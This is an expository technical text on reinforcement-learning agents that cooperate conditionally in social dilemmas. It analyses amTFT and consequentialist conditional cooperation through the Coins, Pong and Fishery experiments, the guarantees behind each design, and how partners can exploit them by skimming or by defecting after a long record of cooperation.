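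Unequal punishments can break the cycle. If A punishes for two steps and B for three, in the same trace both finish punishing after step 8 and cooperate from step 9 on. In a Markov game the agent computes k anew each time from the current state and the size of the offence, so the lengths will vary and some of these cycles will end by chance. Whether a punishment provokes a reply also depends on whether the punisher gains from it. The debit counts only gains, so a punishment that lowers the punisher's own reward adds nothing to the other agent's total and draws no reply. Stastny and colleagues replaced π^D with a policy that minimises the partner's reward. In some games such a policy would also lower the punisher's reward, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is the same as defection.

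The next table compares the drawbacks and benefits of longer punishments, for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a threshold low enough that one defection triggers punishment. The second column gives the discount factor above which a single defection no longer benefits the defector. The last column gives the average payoff of two copies after a false alarm, which is (k + 4)/(k + 1).

| Punishing steps k | Deters partners with γ above | Safety | IncentC | Two copies after a false alarm |
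|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | −0.50 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.54 | −0.25 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.52 | −0.20 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| 8 | 0.501 | −0.11 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

Raising α moves the agent down this table, which helps against a real defector. But in a feud between two cooperators, each sees the other exploit every return to cooperation, which is the behaviour that raising α is meant to counter. Both would punish for longer, and their payoffs would fall towards 1, the payoff for permanent defection.

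The partner in the theorem would not get into this kind of feud, because it plays π^D while the agent punishes it and does not retaliate afterwards. An amTFT agent could imitate this partner by also tracking its own debits as its partner would calculate them. After an accidental defection, it would then expect the punishment, defect alongside its partner for k steps and return to cooperation at the same time, much as Win-Stay-Lose-Shift does. This prevents only feuds that begin with an actual defection. If A punishes B because of noise in A's own rollouts, B's record of its own debits would show no defection, and B could not tell the mistaken punishment from an attack.

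## Approximate Markov tit-for-tat tested in Coins and Pong

The theorem behind amTFT assumes exact values, which no agent has in a game played on a map or from screen images. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore tested the agent in two such games, a small grid game called Coins and a modified version of Atari Pong. In both, the agent's only standard for cooperation was the policy learned through self-play on the summed rewards.

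### Coins

Two players, Red and Blue, move around a 5×5 board on which red and blue coins appear. A player who moves onto a coin of either colour collects it and gets 1 point. If the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points, so the pair's total falls by 1. The pair does best if each player collects only its own colour, but each player is better off taking every coin within reach.

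A rough calculation shows that Coins closely resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that red and blue coins are equally common and that two players who both want a coin are equally likely to reach it first. If both cooperate, each earns an average of 0.5 per coin. If both take everything, each collects half of the coins but loses half of those of its own colour to the other, for an average of 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0. A lone defector gets all the coins of its own colour and half of the partner's, for an average of 0.75, while the cooperator averages 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Holding back therefore lowers a player's own average by 0.25 and raises the partner's by 0.75. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) also treats Coins as a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same values of 0.5 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, and extends the game to four players.

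Coins is still a standard test, but its rules vary so much that scores from different papers are rarely comparable. *VS-Bench* (2025) uses a 5×5 board to test models that take in both images and text. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write Python programs that play the game and can read each other's code. According to that paper, Coins is harder for them than the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma because their training data contain plenty of material on tit-for-tat but no ready-made strategy for sharing coins on a grid. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) uses a 3×3 board whose edges wrap around, with one coin of each colour always present and episodes of only 16 steps. Both players can collect the same coin at once, in which case each gets 1 point and the owner also loses 2, leaving the owner 1 point down.

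### The Pong Player's Dilemma

In ordinary Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and one player's point is the other's loss. Lerer and Peysakhovich changed the rewards so that a player who scores gets 1 and the other player loses 2. Every point lowers the pair's total by 1, so the best result for the pair is a rally in which nobody ever scores.

Pong is harder than Coins for a conditional cooperator in two ways. The players see only the screen, so they must learn to recognise the ball and the paddles from pixels. Rewards are also delayed, because a player defects by hitting a difficult shot but scores only once the ball has crossed the screen. An agent that looked only at immediate rewards would notice the defection when the point was already lost. Paired rollouts can register the debit at the moment of the shot if they run long enough to include the point.

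Peysakhovich and Lerer describe the Pong training in their follow-up paper, *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017), which reuses the same trained policies. They trained a network with four convolutional layers for 38,000 games. Its input was the screen, reduced to 42×42 pixels, and the difference from the previous frame, which shows where the ball is heading. They left out the recurrent layer that the standard software provides because the network played well without it. The trained policies therefore have no memory of the partner's conduct, and an amTFT agent tracks it only through the running total W and the punishment counter.

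### What the two training schedules produced

Lerer and Peysakhovich repeated the two rounds of self-play 100 times for Coins and 18 times for Pong. Under the selfish schedule, players learned to take every coin and to try to win every point in Pong. Under the summed schedule, they learned to collect only coins of their own colour and to hit the ball gently back and forth. Peysakhovich and Lerer found the same contrast in Coins on an 8×8 board, with ten copies of each type of policy.

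The tournament then matched the strategies with one another for 1,000 games per pairing. Training games ended at random times, but tournament games had a fixed length to make payoffs easy to compare. A known last step would normally undermine cooperation, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but it does no harm here because the policies had finished learning and had never trained with a fixed ending they could learn to exploit.

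### The Coins results

Two players who always cooperated earned 68 points each, and two defectors earned 2 each. These scores are the baselines for the amTFT agent's results.

| Pairing in Coins | Payoff |
|---|---|
| An amTFT agent with a copy of itself | 63 |
| A cooperator with an amTFT agent | 65 |
| A defector with an amTFT agent | 32 |
| An amTFT agent with a defector | −14 |

SelfMatch is 63, so two copies kept about 92 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. Each lost 5 points to false alarms and whatever retaliation followed them. If two copies collect as many coins as two cooperators do, the loss corresponds to about five coins out of 136 going to the wrong player. Two copies can in principle punish each other in turn indefinitely, but this cannot have happened often in Coins, because complete mutual defection in one game out of thirteen would account for the whole loss.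 The average is consistent with either a few games going badly wrong or many games having short interruptions in cooperation.

A partner that always cooperated earned 65, 3 points less than it earned with another unconditional cooperator, so mistaken punishment did it little harm. A partner that always defected earned 32, about half as much. The resulting IncentC of 65 − 32 = 33 is the clearest success of the tournament.

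Safety is weaker, at −16. The agent scored −14 against a defector, where a defecting policy would have scored 2. Part of this loss comes before the running total first passes the threshold, and the rest comes from the agent's later returns to cooperation. A count of the coins suggests that the agent spent much of the game defending itself. The pair's combined payoff of 18 implies that roughly 59 of 136 coins went to the wrong player, compared with about 66 between two defectors, again assuming the same total number of coins. But because the agent keeps returning to cooperation, its loss should grow with the length of the game, and a tournament at a single length does not measure how fast.

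### Why Grim Trigger collapsed

Lerer and Peysakhovich also entered a version of Grim Trigger in the tournament. It used the same cooperative and defecting policies as amTFT, but switched to π^D for the rest of the game if the partner took any action other than the one π^C recommended. In Coins it earned 2 points with a copy of itself, as little as an unconditional defector.

There are many ways to cooperate. If a red coin lies two squares to the right and two squares down, Red can go right first or down first and arrive at the same time. Two policies from separate training runs may well take different routes, and even copies of one policy may choose between them at random. The Grim agent wrongly treats an unfamiliar route as defection. An amTFT agent instead compares the values of the two routes, finds that the partner gained nothing by its choice, and records a debit of about zero.

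Even rare differences would end cooperation in a Grim pair. If each player departs from the other's expectation in only one step out of a hundred, the chance that neither has done so after n steps is 0.99^(2n), which is 13 per cent after 100 steps and less than 1 in 20,000 after 500. The real agents' score of 2 on a scale from 2 to 68 means that they stopped cooperating even sooner, almost at the start of the game.

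Grim Trigger differs from amTFT both in how it detects defection and in how long it punishes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. A fuller experiment would have included an agent that matched actions but punished for only a few steps, and another that measured debits but punished permanently. The speed of the collapse suggests that detection was the main problem. Shorter punishments would not have helped much, because an agent that treats every unfamiliar route as defection would start a new punishment soon after ending the last one. Even with better detection, permanent punishment would still have done some harm, since one false alarm would end cooperation for the rest of the game.

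### The Pong results

The follow-up paper gives a complete set of the three scores for the 18 pairs of Pong policies.

| Strategy in Pong | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Always defect | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |

When both players defect, each scores about six times and concedes about six, for a payoff of −5.9. When a defector plays a cooperator, the defector earns 12.3 and the cooperator −24.3, because the defector scores about twelve times and the cooperator hardly ever does. The cooperators had learned to keep a rally going and had little defence against a partner that played to win.

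In Pong, two amTFT agents score about three points between them, while two cooperators score none. The amTFT agents keep roughly 73 per cent of the gain from cooperation, compared with 92 per cent in Coins. Against a defector, an amTFT agent loses 5.2 points relative to mutual defection, while an unconditional cooperator loses 18.4. The agent's partner does better by cooperating than by defecting, but only by 2.6 points. With an unconditional cooperator, the partner does 12.3 points better by defecting, so amTFT shifts the incentive towards cooperation by about 15 points.

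That margin is small enough that discrepancies in the original paper matter. Lerer and Peysakhovich report the three scores in a summary table and the payoff for every pairing in an appendix table. Each score except SelfMatch is the difference between two of those payoffs, so a reader can recompute the summary. The two tables agree for Coins but not for Pong.

| Score in Pong | Original summary | Computed from the full table | Follow-up paper |
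|---|---|---|---|
| amTFT, Safety | −1 | −4 | −5.2 |
| amTFT, IncentC | 2.5 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Grim Trigger, IncentC | −18 | −15 | not tested |

Rounding cannot explain the gaps, because rounding two payoffs to whole numbers changes the difference between them by at most 1, and these figures differ by 2.5 or 3. The captions of the full tables for the two games also appear to be swapped. Every point in Pong lowers the players' combined payoff, so they can never both finish with a positive payoff, and the table in which two cooperators earn 68 each must belong to Coins.

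The follow-up's Safety value is close to the one in the full table, so the summary's −1 probably makes the agent look safer than it was. Its IncentC value of 2.6 is close to the summary's and makes a modest positive incentive to cooperate more likely. An IncentC of 0 would mean that a partner had no reason to prefer cooperation in Pong, and the agent would have failed at its main task. The follow-up is not an independent replication, though, because both papers used the same 18 training runs. Playing 1,000 games per pairing averages out luck within a game but not differences between training runs, and 18 runs are few to establish an effect of this size.

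The disagreement makes no practical difference for Grim Trigger. By either figure, a partner that cooperates with it loses heavily, and −18 is almost exactly the score of an agent that always defects. So in Pong, too, the Grim agent seems to have mistaken other cooperators for defectors soon after the game began.

### Can the agent teach a selfish learner?

Training a selfish learner against the agent can reveal exploits that IncentC misses. Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed an amTFT agent's policies and switching rule, then trained a new learner against it in Coins. The learner came to cooperate, even though it was trained only on its own reward.

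By contrast, the same kind of selfish training in ordinary self-play produced players that took every coin. The learner had the same reward in both cases but a different partner. By Wolfe and Plotkin's condition, with the rough Coins values of 0.25 and 0.75, the learner gains from restraint once its partner's reciprocity exceeds one third. An untrained partner's reciprocity is near zero, whereas the amTFT agent responds strongly to theft from the first game and never unlearns the response, so the learner always has something to gain from restraint.

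The learner still had to discover this, even though taking the partner's coin brings a point immediately, while the punishment comes later as coins lost over many steps, with nothing to link it to the theft. An ordinary learning algorithm made the connection, which is better evidence for the design than the tournament alone. It also suggests that the running total left no easy loophole in Coins, although there may be one that the learner did not find. In 2026, Morri and colleagues also used a frozen agent to induce cooperation in independent learners that would otherwise have settled on defection.

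Lerer and Peysakhovich could not repeat the experiment in Pong because running the teacher took too much computation, so the evidence that amTFT can teach comes from one small grid game. Rollouts at every step are practical in a tournament, but a learner needs tens of thousands of games. If the agent used just ten pairs of 100-step rollouts, every step of real play would require 2,000 simulated steps, and training a Pong learner for 38,000 games would take about as much simulation as 76 million ordinary games.

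### The difficulty of learning Q

A neural network that predicts the partner's Q values would greatly reduce the agent's computation, since two predictions, one for the partner's actual action and one for the cooperative action, could replace a whole batch of rollouts. The network can be trained partly on games between two cooperative policies, using a record of what the partner goes on to earn. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that it also needed training on states that two cooperators seldom or never reach.

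In Coins, a cooperative Blue player almost never steps onto a red coin, so a network trained only on cooperative games has hardly any examples of what happens when Blue does. It may score the step as an ordinary detour, even though Blue gains a point, and assign a debit near zero to an obvious theft. It may just as easily assign too large a debit and cause false alarms. More games between cooperators would not fix this, because almost all the new data would cover situations where the network is already accurate.

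Recording games with defectors would supply the missing situations, but the play after each defection would be wrong for estimating the debit. The debit's Q function assumes that both players return to π^C after the action being evaluated. A real defector goes on to steal more coins, so a network trained on its total reward would attribute the reward from later thefts to the first one and greatly overestimate the debit. To match the definition, either both players have to cooperate after the defection in training games, or the learning rule has to use the cooperative value of the next state instead of the reward that actually followed.

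Rollouts avoid this problem because they simulate the required continuation directly, but they still depend on how the cooperative policies behave in situations they did not encounter in training. A Pong player trained on gentle rallies may miss a hard shot that a better player would return. The rollouts will then predict a point for the partner and record a larger debit than they would against a stronger defender. The larger debit is correct for this agent, because its own cooperative policy would also have missed the ball.

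## Judging a partner by one's own rewards when its actions are hidden

An amTFT agent must see what its partner did to calculate a debit, but in many games the partner's actions are hidden. For example, two companies that fish the same lake from opposite shores may never see each other's boats, so each learns about the other only from its own catch. Peysakhovich and Lerer posted a design for such games in October 2017, three months after amTFT, and revised it in March 2018. They call it consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC) because the agent judges its partner by the consequences for itself.

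A CCC agent has the same two policies as an amTFT agent, π^C and π^D. During the game it tracks a single number, its average reward per step so far, and compares this with a threshold:

T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD.

Here ρ_CC is the agent's average reward when both players follow π^C, and ρ_CD is its average reward when it follows π^C and the partner follows π^D. The agent plays π^C while its average reward is above T and π^D otherwise. α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. If the agent averages 1 per step under mutual cooperation and 0.2 when exploited, and α is 0.25, then T = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8.

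This method needs much less information than amTFT. The agent needs the partner's rewards for training, but during the game it doesn't need to observe the partner's actions or estimate the value of each one. It has to know in advance what rewards cooperation and exploitation normally bring, and those figures have to be meaningful in the game being played.

### Hidden moves and stable averages

The formal setting is a partially observed Markov game, which is a Markov game with an observation function for each player. This function gives the probabilities of what the player sees, given the state and both players' actions. A policy maps this observation to probabilities of actions. Peysakhovich and Lerer consider only policies that use the current observation, so the running average is the agent's only memory of how its partner has behaved. They measure a policy's value by its average reward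 over an endless game, without discounting.

The threshold makes sense only if the game is reward-ergodic, meaning that for every pair of policies, each player's average reward converges with probability 1 to a fixed value that does not depend on the starting state. This holds if, under any pair of policies, there is only one group of states to which the game keeps returning. In a reward-ergodic game, early luck has no lasting effect on the average, so an average that stays low is evidence about the partner.

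A game with a hidden multiplier lacks this property. Suppose the game multiplies all rewards by a number m, which is drawn at random at the start and never shown to the players. With the threshold at 0.8 and m = 0.5, an agent with a perfectly cooperative partner earns only 0.5 per step, so it treats the partner as a defector. With m = 5, an agent whose partner exploits it at every step earns 5 × 0.2 = 1 per step, so it never reacts.

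Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest that in such a game the agent could instead track inequality, for example the ratio of the two players' rewards, which the multiplier does not affect. But the agent would then need to know its partner's rewards during play. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) estimate such rewards by applying a model of an agent's own rewards to what it sees others do. This method does not help when the agent cannot see the others.

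### Two guarantees for the long run

The theorem behind CCC needs further assumptions about the policies. As with amTFT, any two cooperative policies must work well together. The two defecting policies must form a Nash equilibrium that gives both players less reward than mutual cooperation. Finally, a player who mixes π^C and π^D against a partner that always cooperates must earn at least ρ_CC, so that an agent that switches between the two does not harm itself.

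The first guarantee is that if the partner always plays π^C, both players' average rewards converge to what they earn under mutual cooperation. A CCC agent may have bad luck, fall below T and start to defect, but its partner is still cooperating, so by the assumption about mixtures the agent earns at least ρ_CC in the long run. Because T is lower than ρ_CC, the agent's total reward after t steps eventually exceeds tT, the total that would put it exactly at the threshold, by a margin that grows without limit.

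It remains to show that the agent keeps its lead once the lead is large enough. Suppose both players follow π^C from some point on. By ergodicity, there is a number of steps, t₀, after which the average reward from that point stays above T with probability 1 − ε. Rewards are bounded, so the agent can lose only a limited amount before then. If no reward is below −r_max, a lead of t₀(r_max + T) is enough to absorb the largest possible loss. (The paper uses t₀r_max, which is slightly too small, but the result stands because the lead eventually exceeds any fixed amount.) The agent therefore almost certainly defects only a finite number of times, which does not affect the long-run average.

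The second guarantee limits what the partner can earn by defecting. If the partner's policy keeps the agent's long-run average reward below T, the partner's long-run average is at most ρ_DD, the payoff for mutual defection. In that case, the agent's average stays below T from some step on, so the agent always plays π^D after that. Since π^D is part of an equilibrium, no reply to it earns the partner more than ρ_DD.

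A partner that pursues its own long-run reward therefore cannot permanently push the agent below ρ_DD. A hostile partner that is willing to give up reward to harm the agent may be able to, and Peysakhovich and Lerer offer no guarantee against this.

The first guarantee also does not cover two CCC agents, because it assumes a partner that always plays π^C. If both agents' average rewards fall below T at the same time, both defect and each receives ρ_DD per step. CCC lacks amTFT's time limit on punishment, so an agent cooperates again only when its average recovers. When ρ_DD is below T, neither average can recover, and both agents defect forever. This would happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and α = 0.25, where the threshold is 2.25 and mutual defection gives each agent 1.

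### A second threshold for slow manoeuvres

The assumption about mixtures fails in games where cooperating takes several steps. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of a room in which an agent cooperates by walking to the left side and defects by walking to the right. An agent whose average reward hovers around T will keep changing direction and may end up in the middle with no reward, which keeps its average near T.

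To fix this, Peysakhovich and Lerer use two thresholds, both built from the same formula. The agent stops cooperating when its average falls below T_D, which uses a leniency of α_D, and resumes only when the average rises above T_C, which is higher because it uses a smaller α_C. Mixing the policies then has to yield at least ρ_CC only when the agent stays with each policy for long enough. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.2, α_D = 0.25 and α_C = 0.1 give thresholds of 0.8 and 0.92. In total reward, the gap between them is 120 points after 1,000 steps and 1,200 points after 10,000, so the agent switches less and less often as the game goes on. It also takes longer to resume cooperating, since its average has further to climb. Peysakhovich and Lerer expect the single threshold to work in practice even where the stricter assumption does not quite hold, as in Pong and Coins.

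### A threshold for games that end

Early in a game, an agent can't reliably judge its partner by long-run reward rates. After 50 steps, a cooperative pair may have earned little because of where the players started or because rewards are random. The partner's cooperative policy may also differ from the agent's, since training only approximates the best policy. With a fixed threshold, the agent would often mistake cooperation for defection in the early steps, so in finite games it computes a new threshold for every step.

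To do this it runs two sets of simulated games alongside the real one. In one set both players follow π^C, and in the other the agent's simulated counterpart follows π^C while the partner follows π^D. At step t the agent takes the total rewards its counterparts have collected so far and computes

T_t = (1 − α) × (the qth percentile in the cooperative games) + α × (the mean in the exploited games).

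The agent plays π^D at any step where its own total reward is below T_t, and π^C otherwise. To allow for bad luck, the threshold starts from a low percentile of the totals from cooperative games. With q = 0.1, nine out of ten cooperative games exceed this starting value at a given step, and α then lowers the threshold a little further towards the totals from exploited games. Raising either q or the threshold's weight on cooperative games catches defectors sooner but punishes more cooperators by mistake. More cooperative games fall below the threshold at some point than at any one step, so q understates the risk of a false alarm over a whole game.

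In their tournaments, Peysakhovich and Lerer simulated 32 games of each kind and advanced each game one step per step of real play. This takes 64 simulated steps per real step, far fewer than amTFT's rollouts require. The thresholds do not depend on what the real partner does, so a designer can compute them once, for the longest game of interest, and reuse them against every partner.

### Fishery

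Peysakhovich and Lerer built a game called Fishery to test the agent when it cannot see its partner. Two players live on opposite sides of a lake, and each can see and move around only its own side, a 5×5 grid. Young fish appear at random on both sides and mature as they swim to the other side. A player catches a fish by moving onto its square, and gets 1 point for a young fish and 3 for a mature one. A player cooperates by letting a young fish go, which gives up 1 point but gives the partner a chance to get 3.

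Under each reward schedule, 50 pairs of policies trained for 40,000 games. Selfish players learned to catch everything, while players trained on the sum of the rewards learned to leave the young fish. Neither kind of player needed a memory, because its best action with a young fish didn't depend on what was happening across the lake.

Learning algorithms that rely on a neural network to predict future reward, such as actor-critic methods, failed to find the cooperative policy. Peysakhovich and Lerer suspect that the network could not distinguish two situations with very different values. When a young fish disappears from a player's half, either the player has eaten it or it has swum across to the partner. The player sees the same empty water in both cases, but the pair can still expect up to 3 points if the fish has swum across and nothing if it has been eaten.

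An actor-critic method scores an action by its immediate reward plus a network's prediction of the value of what the player sees next. The player sees empty water whether it eats the fish or lets it go. If the network assigns empty water a value v, eating scores 1 + v and letting the fish go scores v. Eating therefore scores higher by 1 whatever v is, even though it lowers the pair's total by 2 if the partner would have caught the fish. Ordinary policy gradient without such a network uses the rewards that followed, including the partner's 3 points, and it did find the cooperative policy.

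For the tournament, Peysakhovich and Lerer drew policies at random from the 50 trained pairs, so the agents faced opponents they had never trained with. Each game lasted 1,000 steps. They illustrate the threshold with q = 0.1 and α = 0.05. With these settings, the agent's reward stayed above the threshold in most cooperative games and soon fell below it in most games where it was exploited.

| Strategy in Fishery | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
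|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 141 | −36 | −31 |
| Always defect | 64 | 0 | −34 |
| CCC | 125 | −3 | 64 |

These scores imply that a cooperator earned 28 points against a defector, and that the defector earned 172. A rough count of the fish gives similar numbers. If cooperators catch only mature fish, 141 points correspond to 47 fish. The 64 points for mutual defection fit if defectors catch about 82 per cent of the young fish on their side and the rest get across. On these assumptions, a cooperator should earn about 26 points against a defector, and the defector about 179.

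The CCC agent earned 61 points against a defector, only 3 fewer than a defector would have earned in its place. It could react quickly because evidence about its partner builds up fast. With a cooperative partner, the agent would catch 47 mature fish in 1,000 steps, or about one every 21 steps, so after 100 steps it should have caught nearly five, compared with about one if its partner was a defector. The partner also has a strong incentive to cooperate. Assuming a cooperator earned about as much with a CCC agent as with another cooperator, a defector earned about 77 points against the CCC agent, less than half of what it earned against an unconditional cooperator.

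Two copies of the agent did less well, scoring 125 points instead of 141 and achieving 79 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. A copy that has bad luck and starts to defect eats the young fish that its partner would have caught later, so the partner's total falls too. If the partner drops below its own threshold before the first copy has recovered, both keep defecting, because mutual defection yields only 64 points over a whole game, too few to bring either back above its threshold. The entire loss could come from complete mutual defection in about one game in five, or from many shorter interruptions.

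### How a good record delays the reaction

The tournament's defectors defected from the first step, which is the easiest case for a rule based on an average. A partner that cooperates first and defects later is harder to detect. The calculations below are worked out from the rule and are not experimental results. They use the basic version with a fixed threshold and no noise, with ρ_CC = 1, ρ_CD = 0.2 and α = 0.25, so T = 0.8.

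After 1,000 steps of mutual cooperation, the agent has collected 1,000 points. If the partner now starts to defect, the agent keeps cooperating and earns 0.2 per step. Its average reaches the threshold after n further steps, where

1,000 + 0.2n = 0.8(1,000 + n),

which gives n ≈ 333. By then the agent has earned about 267 points less than it would have with a cooperative partner. After 10,000 good steps, the partner could defect for 3,333 steps before the agent reacted.

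A partner that has cooperated for t steps can defect for tα/(1 − α) steps before the agent detects it. The rewards cancel out, so this delay depends only on the leniency α and the length of the record. Lowering α to 0.05 cuts the delay after 1,000 good steps to 53 steps but causes more false alarms. For any fixed α above zero, the delay still grows in proportion to the length of the record.

This does not contradict the theorem, since a few hundred steps have no effect on the long-run average of an endless game, but it matters a great deal in a game of known length. Over 1,000 steps, a partner can cooperate for the first 750 and defect for the last 250, and the agent's average reaches 0.8 just as the game ends. An amTFT agent would have recorded a debit at the first defection, however long the partner had cooperated before it.

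### Forgiveness after a long feud

A bad record delays forgiveness in the same way. Suppose the agent has reached the threshold and begun to defect, and the partner keeps defecting for another m steps. If mutual defection gives each player 0.4 points per step, the agent falls 0.4 points further behind the threshold with each step, so the partner must make up a deficit of 0.4m points before the agent cooperates again.

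The partner does this by cooperating while the agent still defects. If the agent earns r per step while defecting, recovery takes 0.4m/(r − 0.8) steps. The theorem's assumption about mixtures requires r to be at least 1, but an agent that exploits a cooperator will usually earn more, say 1.2. The partner can also shorten the recovery by doing the agent favours beyond ordinary cooperation, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize."

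| Steps of mutual defection | Steps to recover at r = 1 | At r = 1.2 | With extra reward, r = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |

An apology costs the partner something, and an impatient partner may decide against it. Suppose the partner earns 0.2 per step while it cooperates and the agent defects, 0.4 if it carries on defecting, and 1 once cooperation has resumed. If recovery takes N steps and the partner discounts future rewards by γ, apologising is worthwhile only if

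γ^N > 1/4.

With γ = 0.99, the discount factor Peysakhovich and Lerer used to train their Pong policies, N must be below about 138. At r = 1.2, recovery takes as long as the mutual defection before it. After about 138 steps of mutual defection, a partner with this discount factor therefore has no reason to resume cooperating, and its incentives are the same as if the agent were playing Grim Trigger.

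### Skimming

A partner can also exploit the agent's tolerance a little at a time. If it defects in a quarter of the steps, evenly spaced, and cooperates in the rest, the agent's average reward is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is exactly the threshold. A partner that defects slightly less often never triggers punishment. The agent's leniency, α = 0.25, is therefore also the limit on how often a partner can defect unpunished.

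A partner gains more by skimming than by always cooperating. If a defector gets 1.2 against a cooperator, the skimmer averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 1.05 instead of 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the skimmer averages 3.5 instead of 3, and the agent averages 2.25. The theorem does not rule this out, because its second guarantee applies only to partners that push the agent's average below T. Cooperating with a CCC agent is therefore better than open defection, but it is not the best reply. The total tolerated profit grows with every step against CCC, whereas a partner can take the tolerated profit only once against amTFT.

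In the finite-game version, the percentile adds to the tolerance. If mature fish in Fishery arrive independently, the cooperative total after 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 21 points and a tenth percentile of about 115. With α = 0.05, the threshold is about 111, so a partner could take some 30 points from an agent with average luck before the agent reacted at the end of the game. The percentile accounts for 26 of those points and α for 4.

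As the game gets longer, the part of the tolerance per step that comes from the percentile shrinks towards zero, because the effect of luck grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The part that comes from α does not shrink towards zero.

Economists studied this problem much earlier. In *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, Rubinstein (1979) considers a court that sees whether someone has committed an offence, such as leaving income off a tax return, but not whether it was deliberate. A person who tries to obey the law still commits the offence by accident with probability p in each period. The court convicts an offender only if the share of past periods with an offence exceeds p plus a margin.

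If the slack is a fixed amount, a person can offend deliberately at half that rate, forever, and the court will punish only a finite number of the offences. If there is no slack, chance keeps pushing honest people's records above p, and the court punishes them infinitely often. Rubinstein's solution is slack that shrinks over time, as

√(2k·p(1 − p)·ln ln t / t), with k greater than 1.

This slack is just wide enough that an honest person's record eventually stays within it for good, but it shrinks toward zero, so it leaves no room for deliberately offending at any steady rate. With p = 0.1 and k = 1.1, the slack is about 2 percentage points after 1,000 periods and 0.07 percentage points after a million. When the court follows this rule, a person who cares about the long run does best never to offend deliberately.

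A CCC designer could likewise shrink the slack α toward zero over time, but only if the agent knew ρ_CC exactly. Separately trained cooperators do not all play equally well. If one of them brings the agent 1 per cent less than expected, that shortfall never averages out, and once the slack is small enough the agent will mistake the cooperator for a defector. Some fixed tolerance therefore seems unavoidable with trained policies, and a partner that knows about it can take that much from the agent without being detected.

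### Starting the record afresh

The long delays, at least, come from a record that never ends. *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) analyses a rule that uses a shorter record. An employer sees a worker's successes and failures but not the worker's effort, and reviews the results every R periods. The worker passes if the number of successes falls no more than B below the average for proper effort. After a failed review, the two sides revert to uncooperative behaviour for M periods, and then a new review period starts with a clean record.

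Radner lets the margin B grow faster than the square root of R but more slowly than R. An honest worker then almost always passes a long review, even though the employer tolerates only a small shortfall per period. If both sides are patient enough, such rules form equilibria arbitrarily close to full efficiency. *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) finds that, under a technical condition on the signals, judging players by privately observed records of this kind gains little over equilibria that use public signals.

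Suppose the agent in the running example reviewed its rewards every 100 steps, with a pass mark of 80 points. If its partner began defecting after 1,000 good steps, the agent would start punishing it within 100 steps instead of 333, and would forgive it after M steps however long the feud had lasted. Two copies of the agent that were punishing each other could also return to cooperation if their penalty periods ended together.

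Skimming would still be possible because, as Radner points out, a worker who has met the quota can coast until the next review. In the example, a partner could cooperate for 75 steps of every 100 and defect for the other 25. A short review period also gives the agent less evidence. In 100 steps of Fishery, it would catch about 4.7 mature fish on average with a cooperator and 3.8 with a partner that defected a quarter of the time, a difference far too small to detect in a single review.

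## Actions or outcomes: where each kind of evidence fails

An amTFT agent uses its partner's actions to decide whether to cooperate, whereas a CCC agent uses its own rewards. Both approaches work in Pong because each player sees the whole screen and wins and loses points, so Peysakhovich and Lerer could compare the two agents directly in 2017. They built both from the same 18 pairs of cooperative and defecting policies, so the agents differ only in their rule for switching between policies.

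### Ordinary Pong

| Strategy in ordinary Pong | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |

The CCC agent does slightly better than the amTFT agent on all three scores, with far less computation. Its leads of 0.6 in Safety and 0.7 in IncentC are too small to mean much with 18 training runs, but its SelfMatch is perfect because two cooperators rally without scoring, so their totals stay at 0 and bad luck cannot push either below the threshold. An amTFT agent estimates debits from random rollouts, so it can falsely detect a defection even during such a rally.

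The agent can also detect a defector quickly from rewards in this game. Suppose the CCC agent uses α = 0.05, as in the Fishery illustration. An unconditional cooperator loses about 24 points to a defector over a game, so the threshold starts at 0 and never falls below about −1.2. The first point the agent concedes lowers its reward by 2, which puts it below the threshold. Ordinary Pong is therefore close to ideal for an agent that judges by results. In Fishery, where catches are random, two copies of the agent lost a fifth of the possible gain from cooperation.

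### Risky Pong

Peysakhovich and Lerer then changed one rule. When a player scored, the opponent now lost 2/p points with probability p, instead of always losing 2. With p = 0.1, the opponent loses 20 points a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. The average loss is still 2, so they kept the policies trained on ordinary Pong. Each game lasted 1,000 steps.

| Score in risky Pong | amTFT | CCC | Always cooperate | Always defect |
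|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfMatch | −3.6 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −5.8 |
| Safety | −3.1 | −12.2 | −23.6 | 0 |
| IncentC | 2.5 | −5.7 | −12.8 | −22.6 |

Against a defector, the CCC agent now scores 12.2 points less than it would under mutual defection, and its partner earns 5.7 points more by defecting than by cooperating. The amTFT agent still protects itself and gives its partner a reason to cooperate.

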